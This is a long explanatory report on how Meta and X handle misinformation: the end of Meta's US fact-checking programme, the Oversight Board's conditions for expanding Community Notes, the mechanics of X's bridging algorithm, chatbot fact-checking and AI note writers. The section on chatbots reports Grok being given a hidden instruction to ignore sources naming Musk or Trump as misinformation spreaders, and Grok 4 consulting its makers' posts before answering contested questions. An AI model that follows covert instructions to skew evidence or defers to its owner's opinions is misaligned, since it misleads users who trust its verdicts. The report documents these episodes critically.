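Meta also decides what fact-checkers may not rate. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* exempts content that was true at the time of writing, most opinion, and speech from politicians. But Meta said in a statement quoted by Poynter (2022) that it would still label and demote an already debunked article or video if a politician shared it. Tech Policy Press' *Hear Me Out* calls the exemption for politicians an indefensible double standard, because ordinary users faced scrutiny that far more influential people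 escaped. The fact-checkers had wanted to check politicians like anyone else.

Fact-checkers have never had the power to remove a post. Meta itself removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interfere directly with political processes such as elections and censuses. It consults outside experts about whether the claim is true and how much harm it might do.

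### Why Meta ended the programme in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the US programme would end. He argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He also called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created.

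The fact-checkers replied that they had never censored anyone. Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, said that "Meta always held the cards". In their open letter, the fact-checkers wrote that Meta's staff decided how to label and demote posts, and that Meta had never acted on their suggestions for less intrusive labels.

Much of this dispute is about whether reducing a post's reach is censorship. A False rating from fact-checkers did limit speech in this way, but Meta had chosen that consequence. It could have kept the labels and stopped demoting posts, which would have addressed the complaint about censorship but not the one about bias. Allen and colleagues' experiment with balanced crowds is evidence against a simple partisan bias in verdicts, but it did not test for bias in which claims fact-checkers chose to check.

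Some observers doubt that either complaint was the real reason. When a reporter asked President-elect Donald Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, he answered, "Probably, yeah." *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* interprets the decision as part of a corporate strategy to win favour with right-wing politicians. EFF, a US digital rights group, said it generally supports moves towards free expression on platforms "regardless of their political motivation", and welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes.

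At the same time, Meta made the less visible change of ending its automatic demotion of suspected misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The old system could slow the spread of a false post before any human had judged it, and Community Notes has no equivalent.

### What the users decide under Community Notes

Contributors to Meta's programme write notes of up to 500 characters, each with a link to a source, and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta built the scoring on X's published algorithm.

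| | Fact-checking programme | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges posts | Certified organisations | Adult users whose accounts meet Meta's conditions |
| What settles the verdict | A fact-checker's rating | Agreement among contributors who usually disagree |
| Identical copies | Software labels them | Software finds them and contributors decide |
| Effect on the post's reach | Reduced for the three worst ratings | None |
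| Politicians' own claims | Exempt | Eligible |

Meta chooses who may contribute to its Community Notes programme, in which languages, how much agreement a note needs and which notes contributors see first. According to *Community Notes*, the programme's official description, "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does," which is true of individual notes unless they break Meta's content rules. Meta's software also pushes some posts down the contributors' list if it predicts that they break other rules, though those may be the posts that most need a note.

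### The Oversight Board's conditions

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, reviews Meta's decisions about content. In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on which countries, if any, to leave out when Community Notes expanded beyond the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, the Board sets out conditions under which Meta should hold back from expanding the program, but neither endorses nor opposes the expansion itself.

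| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' privacy |
| High-risk election | Do not introduce before or during the vote if safeguards are insufficient |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until data show that the safeguards work |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce |
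| Languages the system cannot handle | Delay |
| Violent divisions that do not fit a single axis | Use extreme caution |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |

The condition about a single axis comes from how the algorithm works. It learns from past ratings which line best divides the contributors, whatever that line represents. An expert who advised the Board gave the example of a country split between liberals and conservatives where the ratings happen to follow people's feelings about a football star. The system would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics. Worse, if two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, a hostile note about that minority could win support from both and pass.

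The Board advised Meta to give more weight to harms that notes might cause, such as exposing a contributor to a repressive government, than to cases where notes merely fail to help. It also had serious doubts about how much notes would help. Most of its evidence came from X. One study found that notes there appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. Another put the average delay at 26 hours and found that only 8.3% of proposed notes were ever published. In September 2025, Meta reported a similar share for its own programme, about 6%. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in England, five prominent accounts spreading falsehoods published 1,060 posts on X, one of which received a note.

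Professional fact-checking also has a coverage problem. The Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of the content in their queues. It also considered notes a more proportionate response than demotion to misinformation that doesn't meet the threshold for removal, because notes don't reduce a post's reach. But it objected to using notes as the main or only response, especially since contributors often cite fact-checkers as their sources.

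The Board could not say whether Meta's notes work. Meta gave it a few summary figures in confidence, such as the number of contributors and the average time to consensus, but no record of individual notes and ratings. The opinion therefore contains no empirical analysis of the programme's successes or failures in the United States. The Board also could not confirm that contributors would stay anonymous or that the defences against organised manipulation were adequate. Meta said it had found no coordinated manipulation so far, but outsiders could not check this. X's results are only a rough guide to Meta's, because the platforms differ in size, users and how posts spread.

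### From the opinion to the tests in Latin America

The Board asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria for choosing countries and on how it had applied them. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, lists this recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta promised to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", said these might include a risk matrix, and left the form and content of the reports for later discussion.

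On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing contributor-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test, and fact-checking continues (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). If Meta becomes confident that the product works, it intends to publish notes and move away from fact-checkers in those countries.

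The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that it had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria, and that some of its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries. It approved of testing before launch, but wanted the US results made available before any expansion and urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, made the same request. Mündges points out that Meta did not say in its announcement what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers. Without a standard set in advance, Meta can call almost any outcome of the test a success.

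### How much do Meta's notes cover?

Meta announced that its US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and that over 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. The programme has grown, since only 900 notes became visible in its first six months, according to the EFCSN (2026).

Mündges compares the 50,000 US notes with the 49.3 million labels in the EU. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because the EU is a larger market and its figure counts every labelled copy of a post, while the US figure counts notes. Mündges attributes the gap mainly to the labelling of copies, and writes that each duplicate post needs its own note. Meta's current rules, however, let a note spread to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, but only if enough contributors agree that it should.

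Meta instead compares daily volume, which it says is twice as high for notes as for the fact-checks they replaced. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested whether the notes appear on the same falsehoods. The article, published in Indicator, which covers digital deception, examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a corrective note on 3.0% of them. For X the figure was 20.5%. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

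These percentages measure overlap with one organisation's choices, so they don't show what share of all false posts gets a note. Meta replied that its programme is much newer than X's. Under the old system, though, a partner's rating was enough to label each of these posts.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote since the change. Indicator collected 6,519 Community Notes published in the month before the vote, or about 210 a day (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*). A language model sorted them by subject, and Mantzarlis agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked by hand. The model classed 1,669 of the collected notes, about a quarter, as about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom the old programme had exempted. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks.

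Mantzarlis could do this only because Meta's public page, which displays about 40 recent notes, exposed a fuller data feed. Meta had told the Board it would publish data comparable to X's, which include rejected notes and individual ratings, but it had not done so by November. Outsiders could therefore count the notes that passed but could not see which accurate notes had been rejected.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

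A user of X can ask whether a post is true by tagging Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply. Grok answers publicly within moments, with no fact-checker or vote involved. No published rulebook defines misinformation for it. What it treats as misinformation depends on its training, the sources it finds when it searches, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI adds to every conversation and that users don't normally see.

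In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction in the model's displayed reasoning that told it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

One sentence had changed which evidence Grok took into account, without any retraining. An auditor who tested Grok on vaccines or earthquakes would have found nothing wrong. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after another unauthorised change, in May 2025, led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

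Publishing a model's prompt reveals only part of what shapes its answers. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, although the published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for its makers' views, and the company changed the prompt to discourage this.

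The largest study of these exchanges is *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand. It covers about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, their ratings matched 53% of the time. In 14% of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

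The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64% of the time. The bots therefore did worse than a second professional, but by less than their agreement rates alone would suggest. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X. Grok's verdicts thus varied with how it was set up, and most users of X would have had no way of knowing this.

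NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a harsher test in August 2025. It put ten false claims to each of ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate was 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 33% for Grok and 57% for Inflection's chatbot. With only 30 answers per chatbot, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the best and the worst is too wide for that.

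Chatbots did better in some tests from 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But in the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published articles correcting them. Chatbots may be better at handling foreign propaganda that reporters have already documented than new domestic rumours.

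### Accountable owner or private arbiter?

One argument for company control is that somebody has to choose the rules, and when a company does, users, advertisers and journalists know whom to blame. The company can also act quickly, as xAI did when users exposed the instruction about Musk and Trump. A private service may set its own standards, and many people would trust a government less with the task. On this view, Meta's move to notes is a form of restraint, since the company says it doesn't think it should be an arbiter of truth.

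Critics reply that the company still decides, whichever panel it picks. Zuckerberg announced the replacement of the US system without giving fact-checkers or users a vote. It is also unclear whether the public wanted the change. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 people in which 83%, and 63% of Republicans, supported warning labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had found false.

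The argument from accountability depends on outsiders knowing what a company does and being able to put pressure on it. Users caught Grok's instruction because the model happened to display it, and a company that hid its prompts and its model's reasoning would have avoided the complaint. Meta's critics have had to work from a data feed that the company didn't advertise. An article in Just Security, by people who gave evidence to the Oversight Board, argues that the Board can still meaningfully check Meta's power. But the Board's opinion on Community Notes is not binding, and the article cites reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028.

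## How does Community Notes turn ratings into a decision?

Outsiders can examine X's Community Notes much more closely than Meta's version, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them. Twitter, which became X in 2023, launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Software turns the ratings into a score, and X shows a note to everyone only if its score qualifies it for Helpful status.

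At first the software counted votes, and a note needed 84% of its ratings to be Helpful. Any large group of like-minded raters could therefore decide what the public saw. Twitter replaced the vote count with a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff, describes the design.

### The formula

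The software now codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then finds the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings under this formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. A rater intercept measures how generously one person rates, so approval from someone who likes nearly every note counts for little. The rater factor places that person on a line, and the note factor measures how much a note appeals to one end of the line. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they don't.

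The note intercept is the approval a note receives beyond what the model attributes to raters' generosity and viewpoints. X decides whether to show the note based on this number alone. The original design required an intercept of at least 0.40.

The software estimates the factors from the ratings alone, so two people who usually give the same ratings end up close together on the line.

### Two notes on the same post

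Suppose contributors propose two notes on the Harlow Bay water post. Note A cites the university laboratory's measurements from older houses, and note B cites the water company's annual average. To keep the arithmetic short, let the global mean be 0.2 and every rater intercept be 0, and put every rater at either +1 or −1 on the line.

All 90 raters at +1 approve of note A, and all 10 raters at −1 reject it. The formula has to give 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one:

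0.2 + note intercept + note factor = 1

0.2 + note intercept − note factor = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2 × note intercept = 1, so the note intercept is 0.3 and the note factor is 0.5. Note A stays hidden despite its 90% approval.

Note B gets 90% approval on each side. Both lines equal 0.9, so the note factor is 0 and the note intercept is 0.7. X shows note B, although its raw approval is the same as note A's.

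In this simplified version, the note intercept is always the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2. The number of raters on each side doesn't affect it, so another 9,000 approvals from the +1 side would leave note A at 0.3.

| Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% (note A) | 0.30 | Hidden |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | Hidden |
| 100% | 20% | 0.40 | Shown |
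| 90% | 90% (note B) | 0.70 | Shown |

A note that everyone on one side likes and no one on the other side likes gets the same score as one that half of each side likes. The third row also shows that a note can pass without majority support on both sides, at least in this simplified version.

The real system is stricter because it penalises large intercepts and factors, a technique called regularisation. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts five times as high as the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03). Suppose only people at +1 have rated a note and all of them approve. Any note intercept and note factor that add up to 0.8 would fit the ratings, but the total penalty is smallest when the factor is about 0.67 and the intercept about 0.13. The software therefore attributes one-sided praise mostly to viewpoint until people on the other side have rated the note too.

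### Agreement across a learned divide

The note intercept measures agreement between raters whom the software has placed far apart, not whether the note is true. The formula does not include the laboratory's measurements. Both Harlow Bay notes are accurate, but the hidden one contains the warning that people in older houses need.

Agreement between raters with opposite leanings is still some evidence that a note is accurate. They are unlikely to make the same partisan mistake, and those who dislike a note can easily justify rejecting it if its source is poor. The evidence is weaker when both sides know little about the subject.

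The decision also depends on which divide the software learns. Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single factor because adding a second only reduced the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073 in their data from a few thousand American raters. The Oversight Board's objection to a single axis also applies to the Harlow Bay example, where one in ten raters on each side rejected note B. If those were the people who live in the older houses, they had the most at stake and the best reason to object. But they are spread evenly along the line, so the software detects no divide between them and everyone else.

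### The rules around the threshold

The original system left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It ran the calculation once to get provisional results, then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The system then ran the calculation again. It labeled notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below "Not Helpful" and those between −0.08 and 0.40 "Needs More Ratings".

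X has added many rules since then. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public documentation, X runs several versions of the model side by side. The Core model covers places where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and other versions cover newer countries and particular topics. Each version applies the same formula to a different subset of the ratings, so the main division among raters can differ by topic, which partly answers the objection about a single axis.

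Another rule raises the threshold for a note, or blocks it, when a surprising number of people mark it "Incorrect" given their past ratings. This rule comes closest to testing accuracy, but it still relies on raters' opinions. The 2025 revision also made it easier to reject a note that both sides dislike. A note becomes Not Helpful if at least three people on each side have rated it, average approval is at most 40% on each side, and the average of the two sides is at most 30%.

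### Are the published notes accurate, and do they slow the spread?

The best evidence on the accuracy of notes covers only COVID-19 vaccines. M. R. Allen and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, checked 205 published notes on the subject and judged more than 97% of them accurate. Vaccines have a large body of settled research behind them, so notes about breaking political news could well be less accurate.

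Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what readers believe. In April 2022 they surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors, using 46 notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Some people saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw the same tweet with its note. Those assigned a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

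Twitter also ran an experiment on the live platform, randomly assigning whether users saw notes. Those who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet it. Because assignment was random, the notes very likely caused the difference. However, the experiment measured the behaviour of people who saw a note, and many people see a popular post before it has one.

How much a note reduces a post's total spread depends on how quickly it appears. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours and said that most views come in a post's first hours (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*,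 2025).

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of professional and community fact-checking and rated the impact of both as moderate. One of the studies compared the two directly and found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation.

### Most notes never get a decision

According to *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), a newsletter item written with Indicator's editors, 88% of all notes had the status "Needs More Ratings" in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. The status name is misleading because, under the original thresholds, it covers every note with a middling score. Note A would have this status despite its 100 ratings, and thousands more ratings split the same way would not change that. The 88% therefore includes both notes that hardly anyone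 rated and notes that many people rated and disagreed about, and more raters would help only with the first group.

X stops showing some notes after they have been rated Helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X showed 43,782 of them (10%), but 13,202 of those later lost Helpful status, so only about 7% of all the notes were shown and stayed up. Notes on health or politics, and notes on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to lose that status.

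The share of notes that X publishes has also fallen, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, Indicator reported. This may discourage volunteers. Indicator's co-founder Alexios Mantzarlis and two colleagues compared writers whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The notes were presumably of similar quality, but the writers who got published were 5% more likely to write again.

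### False claims about elections

NewsGuard collected posts on X that spread false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. Only 13 of them had a Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard put the share without a note at 93.1%, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. One post without a note falsely claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reported that the sample covered 27 false claims, 23 of which had no note on any post.

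Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%) were missing accurate notes (Fortune, 2024). The two groups chose their own samples, so the figures don't prove that the programme got worse. They also don't show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or the raters disagreed.

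Because notes and their histories are public, readers can examine closely how Community Notes handled a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, and a minute later it added the votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, a conservative. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Users then posted that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes, which would have been strong evidence of fraud if true. He had received 21,870 votes over the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

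The claim was easy to check against county records. A federal prosecutor in the Trump administration's Justice Department reviewed them and called it false. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight defended it, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status.

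NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of these notes as "No Consensus", meaning they were deadlocked rather than short of ratings. DiResta concludes that when one political side is motivated to believe a claim, disagreement along party lines can block a basic correction. The formula would produce this result, since a complete split in the simplified version gives 0.30 whether the evidence is weak or overwhelming.

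The classification doesn't prove that the raters split by party, and DiResta notes that raters are often people who happened to see the post, which can make the group lopsided. Still, missing evidence is an unlikely explanation here. The system published no accurate corrections in this case, but the same rules also kept all eight notes defending the rumour from the public.

### Coordinated rating and pressure to conform

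Bridging makes it hard for an organised group to get a false note published. If only 10% of the other side approves, even unanimous support from the group's own side gives an intercept of only 0.35 in the simplified version. Hiding a note is much easier because the group needs to change the result on only one side. Suppose 100 people at −1 have rated note B and 90 of them approved. If another 201 people at −1 reject it, approval on that side falls to just below 30%, the intercept drops below 0.40, and the note disappears. X's filters on unreliable raters would make this harder in practice.

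People have tried to change a note's status by organizing ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs, and earned Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note Not Helpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other times when that channel or another one made such requests. The timing suggests that the Kennedy campaign worked, but almost a third of published notes disappear anyway, so the note might have lost its status without the campaign.

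Ordinary partisanship can have the same effect without anyone organising it. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumps once a note becomes public. Raters with views like the writer's become more supportive, while those with opposing views become more negative. Their simulations suggest that opponents' negative ratings account for much of the disappearance of public notes. A note can therefore become public after a small group of fairly open-minded people rate it, then lose that status when publication attracts more partisan raters.

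X's method of selecting trustworthy raters also gives people who expect to be in the minority a reason to rate with the majority or not rate at all. Since September 2022, contributors have earned points when their ratings match a note's final status and lost points when they don't, and new contributors need enough points before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' positions before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

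These figures could reflect people hiding their real opinions or becoming less partisan. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the programme expanded soon afterwards, so the new rule was not the only change. But Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits their explanation better than a general change in mood. If they are right, the points system produced some of the agreement that the algorithm detects. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if those raters often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this method predicted ratings better than X's.

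### Is silence better than a contested correction?

Twitter's designers deliberately accepted many missed corrections because they considered a wrong note much worse than a missing one. Wojcik and colleagues write that they valued precision over recall because poor notes would put the community and its reputation at risk. A correction that half the audience considers partisan might persuade nobody and make people distrust the next note too. ISD describes a "paradox of consensus", in which people trust notes partly because notes rarely touch controversial subjects, so showing more notes could erode that trust.

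Some of Twitter's own results count against this argument. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the old vote count, which did not require support from both sides, still made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the bridging algorithm. But the survey showed each person a note only once, so it couldn't measure the slow loss of trust in the programme that the designers feared.

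Community Notes works well against scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no political party has an interest in defending. It fails most often on claims that a large group wants to believe, including claims that an election was stolen. Readers who know that X attaches notes to false posts may even take a missing note as a sign that the post is accurate. DiResta accepts in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that the consensus rule makes notes seem more legitimate, but objects that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often never appear.

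One compromise is to keep the bridging rule for most notes and have experts review the most widely seen claims. Brandtzaeg and colleagues favour such a hybrid. The Los Angeles rumour would have qualified for expert review, and professional fact-checkers had already published corrections. Under X's rules, those corrections could appear on the posts only as sources in a note, and the notes were deadlocked.

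## Who is in control when AI writes the notes?

Since September 2025, automated accounts called AI note writers have drafted notes for X's contributors to rate. Developers can build one with X's Grok or another company's language model and connect it to Community Notes through an API. When sign-ups opened, X's slogan was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", according to The Week's *A new era for fact-checking on social media* (2025). Like a note written by a person, a note drafted by AI needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

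### The entry test and the feeds

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by X's own Community Notes staff, gives the fullest account of the system. A new AI writer must first pass an automatic test of its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must contain a working link, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past notes and ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

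These checks do not establish that a note is true, since a false note with a working link and a neutral tone could pass all three. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, and 32 had gone on to submit notes to raters.

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose posts from four feeds. X fills these feeds with posts that users have requested a note on or shown doubt about, for example by asking Grok in a reply whether the post is true.

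| Feed | Signals from users | Posts a day | What an AI writer needs for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, highest demand | 428 | A pass in the entry test |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and at most 10% of notes rated Not Helpful |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | The same as for Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | The same, plus at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days |

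Posts reach the larger feeds sooner. The median post was about ten hours old in the Small feed and three hours old in the XXL feed. Writers with access to the XXL feed can therefore get their notes to raters earlier.

### The hit rate and the quota

The hit rate also determines how many notes an AI writer may submit each day:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all counted notes

X calculates the hit rate over the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. Suppose a writer has 15 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful notes and 80 undecided ones that each have at least ten ratings. Its hit rate is (15 − 5) / 100 = 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. At 15% the limit is 200, and at 20% it reaches the maximum of 500. X also calculates the rate over the writer's last 100 notes and uses whichever is higher.

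Raters can quickly slow down an AI writer that produces bad notes. If they judge three of its last five decided notes Not Helpful, its limit drops to five notes a day, and if they judge eight of its last ten Not Helpful, the limit drops to two. The standard is also higher than most people would meet. By a similar count, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

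The quota discourages spam, but it also penalises writers for covering divisive subjects. If the writer in the example adds 20 notes on election rumours and raters deadlock over all of them, its hit rate falls to 10/120, or 8.3%, and its limit falls from 50 to 38, even if every note was accurate.

### X's own writer, step by step

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's staff built and released as open-source software. Its first component, the Notable Post Model, predicts whether a post will earn a Helpful note. It uses the post's content, how many people have viewed and shared it, how many followers its author has, and what happened to notes on the author's earlier posts. The model lets through 17% of the posts in the XXL feed and discards the rest, including about a quarter of the XXL posts on which people had earned a Helpful note.

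Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts, and either can decline to write a note. One is a standard model with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has extra training on Community Notes data to help it write notes people will find helpful. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one.

Next, programs called rejectors filter the drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok model, predicts whether raters will approve the note. A second rejector compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. For example, if the note says a photograph is old, the cited page must show the same photograph.

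After a note is submitted, a deletion model checks the incoming ratings every minute and withdraws the note if it is unlikely to reach Helpful status. The model needs at least five ratings to do this, or three or four if its confidence is very high.

In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. Its filters discarded about five in six before any contributor saw them. It submitted the other 40,000 or so, and about 3,600 of those reached Helpful status. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings.

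These results address a shortage, since most notes on X never get a decision. The number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but perhaps nobody would have written a note on others anyway.

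### Who runs the AI accounts?

For the first year, outsiders could see how much the AI accounts wrote but not who owned most of them. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible to the public, and attributed this power to a "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the free-market US think tank R Street, warned that a few unidentified operators could control much of what users see.

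Miller and colleagues revealed that X was the main operator. In October 2026, DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis reported that six accounts running the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September, and 55% of all notes that reached Helpful status. They argue that Community Notes was meant to take the power to define misinformation away from the company, and that X has now reclaimed much of that power.

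Miller and colleagues argue that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". They add that the Community Writer uses only the public API and is subject to the same entry test, quota and scoring algorithm as everyone else's software. Anyone can also read its code and prompts, unlike those of most AI writers.

X has large advantages even when outsiders have equal access to the API. DiResta and Mantzarlis point out that X's engineers can use Grok and search X's posts for free, while outsiders must pay. X also prohibits developers from using its API or content to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models, although its staff trained CN Grok on Community Notes data. The daily limit applies to each account, so running six accounts multiplies it. Outsiders can run several accounts too, but few could afford to produce 240,000 drafts a month.

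X also writes the rules that its own accounts follow. It decides what counts as a hit, how many notes each hit rate allows, and what record an account needs to access the larger feeds. Miller and colleagues give sensible reasons for these choices, mainly saving raters' time. But if a different formula would be better for the public but worse for the Community Writer, X would have to choose between them.

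### What contributors still decide

Contributors keep the power to approve notes, but software makes most of the earlier decisions in the Community Writer and decides whether to withdraw a note.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What people outside X can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts enter the feeds | X's software, using signals from users | Request a note |
| Which of those posts get a draft | The Notable Post Model | Write a note themselves |
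| What the draft says and cites | Two Grok models | Suggest sources when requesting a note |
| Whether raters see the draft | The rejectors | Nothing |
| Whether the public sees the note | X's algorithm, using contributors' ratings | Rate the note |
| Whether to withdraw the note | The deletion model, using early ratings | Nothing once it has gone |

Contributors' power to approve AI notes is substantial. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in January 2021, which contributors kept from the public.

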